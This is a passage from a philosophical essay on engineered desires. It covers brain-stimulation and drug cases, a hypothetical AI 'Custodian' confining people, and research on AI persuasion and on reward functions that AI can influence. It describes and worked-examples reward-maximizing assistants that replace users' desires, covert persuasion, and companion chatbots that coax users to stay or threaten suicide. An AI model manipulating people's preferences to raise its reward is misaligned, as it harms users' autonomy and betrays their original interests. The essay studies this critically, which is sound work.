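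Mantione and colleagues suggest that the accumbens might encode musical preference itself, or that the stimulation might have changed how wider brain circuits process rhythm and tone. They also suggest that Cash's music suited the confident man Mr. B. had become, since he felt like the hero of a movie when he listened to it. They doubt that his interest in it was a new obsession, because he enjoyed the music and wasn't distressed when he couldn't play it.

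None of these explanations would let a surgeon deliberately produce a love of Johnny Cash in another patient. The doctors had found an effective setting within six weeks of the operation, but Mr. B. heard the song months later, by chance. Perhaps the stimulation made him ready to fall for some kind of music, and Cash happened to be on the radio. He was aware of the likely cause, remarking that Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation, and this didn't spoil his enjoyment. If he was right, the influence wasn't covert in Colburn's sense.

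Other patients with electrodes in the same region report broader changes. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 of them. One compared the moment the current came on to suddenly being very much in love. Another felt happier and less anxious, but also more indifferent ("What do I care?"). *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman whose compulsive cleaning improved after accumbens stimulation. She also quit smoking and lost weight, though it remained unclear whether the stimulation was responsible.

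### Gambling and buying on Parkinson's drugs

Drugs have changed the desires of far more people, again as a side effect of medical treatment. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine and help patients move, but they also act on the brain's reward pathways. In 2000, doctors first reported compulsive gambling in patients on dopamine treatment.

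*Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German clinical guideline, lists gambling, compulsive buying, hypersexuality and binge eating as common problems. In the largest survey it cites, of more than 3,000 patients, 14% had at least one of these disorders, and a third of those had more than one. A French study that followed patients taking dopamine agonists found that 46% developed a disorder within five years. This figure is higher partly because it counts new cases over several years, and only among people on these drugs. Prevalence estimates also ranged widely, from 2.6% to 34.8%, in the studies that Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*.

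The difference between Parkinson's patients and other people is smaller for gambling alone. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives rates of 1.7% to 6.1% among patients, against a lifetime rate of about 0.9% to 2.5% in the general public. Patients are at higher risk if they developed the disease young, have been depressed, score high on impulsivity, or have a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse. These resemble the risk factors for addiction in anyone. But the typical Parkinson's patient has a reputation for being cautious, punctual and rigid, so doctors were surprised when some became gamblers.

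The drugs don't seem to carry a desire for any particular thing. The same class of medicine leads one patient to gamble, another to shop and a third to overeat, presumably depending on what each already found tempting. The drugs don't make patients content either. The guideline defines these disorders as failures to resist a *harmful* impulse, and describes the gambling as beyond the patient's control. A patient may badly want to place a bet and also wish he didn't want to. If a Custodian put such a drug in the valley's water, the residents might gamble a lot and still want to leave.

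Drugs can also weaken a desire. In a 2025 trial by Christian Hendershot and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took either a placebo or semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but didn't drink on fewer days. This is closer to deliberate targeting of a desire than what happened to the Parkinson's patients. But the drug reduced an appetite the participants already had, and the trial was too small and short to show how long the effect would last.

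### Asking for more voltage

A change in mood can lead to a new desire, because someone who has felt much better may want to feel that way again. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a case in which doctors had to decide how happy a patient should be. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the case in detail. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When the battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

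At one volt the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8, and at two volts he rated them 3 and 6. At four volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on three volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked for a higher setting, to be a little happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for natural changes of mood. The man accepted this but after a while stopped coming to his checkups and disappeared.

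It isn't clear that the stimulation engineered his wish for more. He had tried four volts and learned something true about it. The wish to be a little happier is also common among people who have never had brain surgery.

Synofzik and colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to using brain stimulation to make healthy people happier. Their practical objections were that it had no proven benefit for them, could cause serious harm, and was expensive. They also noted that a small change in the stimulation settings can turn a healthy good mood into mania. A doctor therefore has to consider how a given level of happiness affects a particular patient's life, rather than just maximize it.

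Frank retells a case that doctors described in 1986. An American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a device that let her control the current. She found the stimulation erotic and began turning it up almost to full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on the finger she used. The electrode had produced, or at least fed, a desire for more stimulation so strong that it crowded out most of her others, and satisfying it whenever she wanted ruined her life.

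Not all mood-altering stimulation has this pull. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered treating depression with electrodes in a different brain region, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. One of her patients went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did. Mayberg's critic Thomas Schlaepfer, who does stimulate part of the reward system, says the worst effect he has seen from too much current is a tingling like that from too much coffee.

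Unlike the valley residents, the German patient could leave when he didn't like his doctor's decision, and perhaps find another doctor. This difference is important because people under a Custodian would have nobody else to ask.

### How precisely anyone can aim

Surgeons can position electrodes to the millimeter, as they did with Mr. B.'s, but it is hard to predict what a given contact will do to a person's mind. In Mayberg's first operation, nine volts through one contact did nothing, and then a contact half a millimeter higher brought on a sudden calm. About two-thirds of contacts have no notable effect on mood, according to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*. Those that do may be acting partly elsewhere in the brain, since stimulation changes activity in areas far beyond its target, as *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*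 explains. Mood can also shift when doctors are aiming at something else. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recorded such a case on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, which involved a common target for treating movement problems in Parkinson's disease.

Clinicians can raise some patients' moods within minutes and adjust the level. They can also strengthen or weaken a broad appetite in some people, often without meaning to. Of these patients, only Mr. B. acquired a lasting preference for something as specific as a particular singer, and nobody intended this. No clinician in these cases chose a specific desire in advance and then produced it.

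In custodian engineering, the Custodian does that to several thousand people in a week. The compound has to give all of them a desire to stay, although even the drugs that cause compulsive gambling do so in only some of the people who take them. The desire has to be for this valley, and not a general indifference to going anywhere, which would be easier to produce and much worse to live with. The compound also has to leave their love of their children and their interest in carpentry as they were, which the American woman's electrode did not do.

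The departed engineer case assumes even more, because the visitor installs the desire once and dies, and the residents still have it ten years later. Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash ended when his stimulator's battery ran down. The effects of an upbringing of the kind Mill describes can outlast the people who gave it, but it takes years of repetition and a fair number of people rebel against it. The visitor would need a method that works as quickly as brain stimulation and lasts as long as the effects of an upbringing, and nobody has one. The thought experiment is still useful, because a superintelligent engineer might find such a method and the moral question doesn't depend on how it works. But we can't learn from the clinical cases what it would be like to have a precisely engineered desire.

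Huxley's director moves from shocks to sleep lessons because shocks are too crude to teach fine distinctions. For those, Huxley writes, "there must be words". Conversation can lead someone to want a valley rather than a coast, which brain stimulation can't yet do.

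## How an AI system comes to change what people want

An AI system can change what people want without anyone choosing the new desire. If its designers reward it for satisfying people, it can raise its score by getting them to want something that is easier to give.

### Ten evenings

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a woman who wants to spend her evenings with friends. Over ten evenings, the assistant earns 10 points each time she gets what she wants. Her friends are busy, so it can arrange company only 30% of the time. If it keeps trying, it can expect 10 × 10 × 0.3 = 30 points.

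It could instead spend the first two evenings turning her desire for friends into a desire to talk to the assistant. It earns nothing on those evenings, but on the other eight she wants something it can provide 95% of the time, so its expected score is 8 × 10 × 0.95 = 76 points. That is more than double the first plan's score, but the second plan is worth 0 by her original desire because she never sees her friends.

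The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Over *n* evenings, the assistant scores 3*n* by leaving her desire alone and 9.5(*n* − 2) by replacing it, so replacement is ahead by the third evening, 9.5 to 9. Even if she hated the first two evenings so much that the assistant lost 20 points on each, replacement would score 36 over ten evenings, compared with 30 for leaving her desire alone.

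The assistant has no special incentive here to change her. If it could use the same two evenings to find her new friends who were free 95% of the time, it would also expect 76 points. Its choice depends on which option takes less effort, and a Custodian that has closed the pass has made it very hard to give people what they already want. It can satisfy a desire for the coast 0% of the time, so almost any replacement desire would score better.

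*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the same point to whole economies. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but this evidence weakens when a system satisfies wants it helped create.

### A model in which the judge changes

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world and takes an action. The world then changes, and a reward function, which stays fixed throughout, scores the result. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

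In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a person a different reward function for each cognitive state she can be in. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world, so the same event can get different scores depending on which state's reward function is used.

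Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at the time, showing him the theories at every step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Before his conversion Bob would want the system never to show him the theories, but afterward he would want it always to. Since no policy is best by both standards, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

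They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximizes satisfaction as people experience it will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The system loses reward once, when it changes the person, and gains reward in every later period. In the example of the ten evenings, the average is 9.5 with the change and 3 without it.

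Making the system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It rules out influence that takes many steps and can make slower rewards not worth pursuing, but some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that considers only the next click will always choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

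On one definition, a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. By this definition, the Custodian influences the residents in custodian drift as well as in custodian engineering, because they would have kept wanting the coast if the Custodian had left the pass open. The definition identifies whether a system caused a change in desire, but it doesn't distinguish closing a road from acting on a mind.

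### Eight objectives and their faults

If satisfaction at each moment is the wrong target, designers need another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so it gives influence an even freer hand |
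| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in desires she would have outgrown, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still favor influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her desires develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
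| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still favors quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that designers pick as correct | Designers must decide which is correct, and pursuing it can still change her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often permits only inaction |

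Two of these resemble how AI systems are already trained. Real-time reward is close to how recommender systems learn from clicks, and final reward to how chatbots are trained on people's ratings of finished answers. Training on those ratings might help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them.

Initial reward, which judges outcomes by a person's original desires, would protect the woman's desire for friends, since replacing that desire scores 0 and arranging company scores 30. But it can also lead an AI to change what someone wants, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, rating it at −10 per step. Initial reward still favors pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because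 it counts only his original ambition.

After a landslide, the valley residents' desires would drift even if an AI did nothing. An AI that maximizes natural shifts reward would judge the tenth year by those drifted desires, so it would assign little value to having cleared the pass by then. Using this objective means accepting whatever desires drift produces as the proper standard, which is what people dispute about adaptive preferences.

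Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would find it at least as good as inaction. From the allowed policies, the AI picks one for which no allowed alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This is safe, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction. They suggest that when this happens, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

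The examples are simple, and the model assumes that the AI already knows people's reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with full knowledge. They also point out a more serious limit, which is that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. If the −100 stood for a child's first piano lesson and the +100 for each lesson after it, most people would want the AI to go ahead. The reward numbers don't show whether the change came about through practice or deception, and the model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how her preferences change.

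Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They would have AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, with everyone affected negotiating and agreeing on those standards. This makes sense for an assistant that people can replace, but it is harder to apply to a Custodian, because its subjects have no power to bargain with it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will shape preferences and want to regulate how it does so. They would require, among other things, that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the process be protected against manipulation. In the valley cases, residents reach the same verdict on reflection whether their desire drifted or the Custodian installed it, so the first requirement wouldn't catch the engineering,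 and preventing it would depend entirely on the second.

### Electrodes, and a custodian that doesn't care

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a blunt early version of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that a superintelligent AI whose final goal was to make us happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. He called this "perverse instantiation", in which an AI meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. The AI might understand this intention and still implant the electrodes, because its goal is to make people happy rather than to carry out its programmers' intentions.

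The electrodes, like soma, change a person's mood, while the assistant in the ten evenings replaces a desire. Both happen because the target is a mental state, which the AI can change directly.

Unlike Bostrom's AI, whose goal mentions happiness, a Custodian might keep people alive for a reason unrelated to their welfare, such as a promise or scientific curiosity, and still prefer them contented. Unhappy people sabotage equipment and try to escape, and stopping them takes some effort even when they have no chance of succeeding. Contented people might also reassure others whose cooperation the Custodian still needs, perhaps other AIs. Or its training might have left it with a satisfaction score to maximize, so that it pursues high ratings without caring about the people who give them, as a student can pursue grades without caring about the subject.

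The first two reasons get weaker as the Custodian gets stronger. A ruler that nobody can resist loses little to hopeless plots and needs few allies. If it only wants quiet, resignation will do as well as contentment, and it may get resignation by waiting. It would then have reason to engineer desires mainly if the resentful early years were harmful to it or if the engineering took very little effort, as it might well for a superintelligence.

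### How well AI persuades

Current AI systems can try to persuade people through conversation, though they can't implant desires directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

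| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

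AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

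In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

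Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one of three groups used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

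The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. When attitudes are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open conversation did, partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was still only 0.068, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median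 of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably favored the open conversation too, since the researchers measured its effect immediately. But covert arguments had less effect even among users who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous day.

Velez and colleagues find this partly reassuring. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, so a company that argued harder might lose customers. Campaigners already have reason to take notice of open persuasion. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

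Little of the reassurance applies to the valley. The Custodian doesn't have to wait for a resident to mention the coast, and residents who find it pushy can't switch to a competitor. The Custodian could also hold the open conversation every week, which might make up for the fading, though neither experiment tested that.

### From opinions to desires

Someone who changes her mind about basic income may still want what she wanted before. Perhaps she always wanted poor families to be secure, and the chatbot convinced her that the payments would help. In that case she has changed her opinion about the means, possibly by learning something true. The donations needn't involve a new desire either, since a person who already cared about children could give more after hearing what a pound buys. Replacing the woman's desire for friends is different because it changes what she wants.

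Moral judgments are somewhat closer to desires, since they concern what matters and not just what works. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the wrongness of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Ratings of acts they had judged leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and ratings of acts they had judged harshly fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes remained two weeks later, while ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change.

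The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this tendency as the explanation for the change. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their only evidence is that people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

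A chatbot can shift people's priorities without being instructed to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a standard questionnaire, those who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to their ties and duties to others. This was a moderate shift (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) in what was uppermost in people's minds, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

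The best evidence about wanting comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that included joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user's life. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

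At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. They came to feel less understood by the AI, and four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

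Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which can also happen in addiction. The woman in the ten evenings might likewise come to want to talk to the assistant while enjoying it less and less, and her assistant would still score 76. The effects here are much milder than addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and it could partly reflect the ordinary tendency to want something more when it is about to go away. Still, a few minutes a day with a chatbot strengthened a desire that people hadn't set out to gain.

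### Desires that nobody intended

Optimization can lead a system to act on people's minds and change their desires even though nobody, including the system, aimed at the change. This case falls between deliberate engineering by a custodian and natural drift.

Suppose the Custodian makes the valley's evening broadcasts, tries thousands of small variations, and keeps whichever ones raise satisfaction ratings. Programs about local music get slightly higher ratings than programs with ships, because the ships remind people of the coast. After ten years the broadcasts show no ships, and the residents want to stay in the valley. The Custodian's records contain only programs and ratings, with no mention of the coast. But these programs lasted because they changed what the residents wanted, so the new desire isn't an accident in the way that Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash was. His doctors would have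 been just as pleased with his treatment if he had still preferred the Rolling Stones.

Parts of this process already exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for cases that risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their values. In some, users asked Claude to script romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe risk more often than average. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes chose the riskier answer.

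Developers use such ratings and models to train chatbots, so training could strengthen this behavior without anyone wanting it. Sharma and colleagues add that users may like to defer, in which case the chatbot is satisfying a desire they already have.

Something similar may be happening with warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. Ratings from short conversations would favor warmth, because they capture its early appeal and miss the later decline. No study has traced the whole process from ratings to training to a new desire in users, and developers may have intended some of the trend. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, whose makers profit when users stay. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and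 claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A company might have aimed only for longer conversations and got the threat as a by-product.

Carroll and colleagues observe that it is fairly simple to build a system that influences people deliberately, since the designer can reward it for the result. It is much harder to build one that doesn't influence people as an unwanted side effect. A well-meaning designer can therefore easily build a system that changes what people want, so someone has to look for changes that the reward doesn't measure.

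Whether changing people's preferences unintentionally counts as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent. But a superintelligent Custodian is more likely than a recommender system to detect how its broadcasts change what people want. Once it knows that the residents no longer want the coast, and why, it has to decide whether to bring back the ships.

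## Whether the contented subject is worse off

If the Custodian never brings back the ships, the residents will stay content, and it could argue that it has not harmed them. Even if that is true, it could still have wronged them. To harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, whereas to wrong her is to treat her in a way she can justly complain about. A landslide may ruin a farmer whom nobody has wronged, and a lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her even if her life goes on exactly as before.

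Calling the residents "worse off" also requires a comparison, as it did with the blind hens. In the departed engineer case, a landslide closed the pass, so the visitor can fairly compare the residents with people pining behind a closed pass. The Custodian closed the pass itself, so it is also responsible for the loss of the coast, and its residents must also be compared with people who can still go there.

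### Pleasure, and lists of good things

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The residents of all four valleys have the same moods in the tenth year, so from then on a hedonist would rate their lives equally. Over the whole ten years, a hedonist would favor engineering because it spares people the resentful period. If the valley were more pleasant than the coast, a hedonist would have to say that the Custodian had benefited its residents by keeping them there.

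The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experience they like while cutting them off from the real world. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. But the residents' friends and orchards are real, so someone who rejects the machine could still think the residents live well.

On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bad might include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity. The residents have many of the goods. The loss of liberty counts against life in both Custodian valleys, and manipulation counts against life in both engineered ones. An objective-list theorist can therefore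 hold that a resident with an installed desire has a worse life than a neighbor whose identical desire arose through drift.

A skeptic might suspect that manipulation is on the list only because it wrongs people. If so, the theory would count the same wrong again as a harm.

### A machine that makes people want what happens

A ruler who can change desires poses the greatest problem for desire satisfactionism. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes this as the view that getting what one wants is good in itself, not getting it is bad, and stronger desires count for more. On standard versions, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants happens, even if they never find out.

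In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that uses minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. She returns to the real world and is never frustrated again, but she also has no reason to change anything, so she sinks into lethargy. Hedonism implies that she should enter the machine because she will enjoy everything, and desire satisfactionism implies the same because all her desires will be satisfied. Forrester thinks entering would clearly be bad for her, and perhaps worse than entering Nozick's experience machine, because it would make her a pitiable kind of person rather than just put her in pitiable circumstances.

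Custodian engineering is much milder than Forrester's machine. It changes what the residents want in one respect, and they still plant trees, argue about the school roof and hope for better weather. They don't have the lethargy that accounts for much of what makes Forrester's case repellent. But Forrester regards the machine as only the extreme case of something ordinary, because everyone's desires change and a desire satisfactionist needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones.

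One way to assess whether the contented subject is worse off is to judge the change by the desires they had before it. By that standard, losing a desire nearly always looks like a mistake, because someone who no longer wants a thing is less likely to bring it about. For example, adults who wanted to be astronauts as children would have been wrong to give up that desire.

We could instead judge by the desires she has afterward. Suppose she could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire would favor its own object, so they tie, and woodworking seems to break the tie because it is much easier. But if easily satisfied desires are better, then desires that are already satisfied are best, and those are the only desires the machine supplies. The assistant in the ten evenings followed the same reasoning.

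In the valley, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories, the change is bad judged by the earlier desires and good judged by the later ones. This is true whether the desires drifted or were engineered.

### Making desires fit together

Some desire satisfactionists reply that a change is rational when it makes a person's desires more coherent. For instance, she shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, and she should want the means to her ends. These norms support small adjustments that grow out of what she already wants. Her desires after using the machine may be consistent with one another, but they do not grow out of the ones she had before.

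Forrester doubts that coherence can do this. Observation keeps beliefs tied to the world as people make them more coherent, but it is unclear what would constrain desires in the same way. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes using people's judgments of lives they have lived. Forrester answers that someone who had lived in the desire machine would judge that life excellent. Each person also has only one life to judge, which is too little to guide her through changes along the way.

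Coherence also gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. A grown woman's desires are not a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, but it was not irrational for her to grow up. A person with no desires is coherent, but she would be better off with some. Stalin's desire to have his enemies in Siberia was coherent with the rest of his desires.

Even if coherence gave someone a reason to stay out of the machine, it wouldn't show that life inside goes worse. Someone who had spent her whole life there would still have more desires satisfied than most people outside. The coherence theorist must then say that a person ought, for her own sake, to refuse something that would make her better off, which is a strange position for a desire satisfactionist.

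Coherence also gives an awkward result in the valley, because the more of a person the Custodian rewrote, the better the result would do on this test. Bovens's account of sour grapes implies that removing only the residents' wish to live on the coast would leave their desires fitting together badly, so the Custodian would have to remove their love of swimming and sea air too.

### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

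Forrester's own proposal is that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more fitting it is. Fear is fitting when its object could harm the person, and a belief is fitting when it is true. He argues that a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting when the object is desirable. The machine makes people want all the injustice in the world. Injustice is not desirable, so on his view they gain little or nothing when that desire is satisfied.

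Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires. Before she enters the machine, four are satisfied, each with a fittingness weight of 0.9, so her well-being is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Afterward all ten are satisfied, but with a weight of only 0.2 each, so her well-being falls to 10 × 0.2 = 2.

The verdict depends on these weights, which are invented. If her new desires had a weight above 0.36, she would be better off in the machine. The verdict also depends on ignoring her frustrated desires, as Forrester's formula does. On Heathwood's definition, frustration is bad in itself. If each of her six frustrated desires subtracted 0.9, her total before the machine would be 3.6 − 5.4 = −1.8, and whatever positive weight her new desires had, she would be better off entering the machine. Forrester's verdict would then hold only if some satisfied desires counted against her. That may be right for a desire that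 injustice continue, but it is harder to believe of a desire for rain on a rainy day.

Another problem is who may set the weights. Forrester accepts that his theory is no longer purely subjective, because it assesses desires by a standard that doesn't depend on what the person happens to want. If the Custodian applied that standard, it could give 0.9 to wanting the valley and 0.2 to wanting the coast, and the sum would justify what it had done. The residents could set the weights little more reliably, since the Custodian has already shaped their sense of what is worth wanting. Forrester could reply that nobody sets the weights, just as nobody decides which beliefs are true. That would settle what well-being is, but people living under a Custodian would still have no trustworthy way to measure it.

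The standard can also differ between creatures. In Forrester's example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. A sufficiently powerful engineer might therefore change what is fitting for people by changing what they are like.

The weighting also does not obviously give grounds for condemning custodian engineering. The valley has good doctors, enough food and everyone the residents love, so their desire to stay may be fitting however it arose.

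### Parfit's harmless drug

Parfit asks whether creating a desire in someone and then satisfying it does her any good. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You have an endless supply. Unlike soma, the drug isn't pleasant. The desire isn't painful either, unless it goes unmet for an hour, and the rest of your day is unchanged.

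You go on regretting your addiction, but only mildly. If satisfying your desire for the daily injection counts for 9 and the regret for −2 (again, the numbers are invented), then on a theory that adds up satisfied and frustrated desires, the drug improves your life by 7 every day. Parfit finds this implausible.

Parfit considers a theory of well-being that ignores any desire a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony strongly wants it to stop and would also prefer not to have that desire, so the theory would imply that agony isn't bad for her. He thinks it better to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. If you preferred not to become addicted to a drug and would now prefer to be cured, then on this view the drug has not benefited you.

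Heathwood objects that many people rarely think about their lives as a whole, and animals can't, yet their lives can still go well or badly. He develops a different answer in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. Wanting something can mean just being disposed to try to get it, or it can mean being genuinely attracted to it, and he thinks only attraction matters for well-being. Parfit's addict reaches for the syringe each morning, but it doesn't appeal to her.

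Neither answer shows that the valley residents are worse off, because their desire to stay is a global preference and the valley truly appeals to them. Parfit's case is persuasive largely because the addict regrets being made an addict, and the residents have no regrets.

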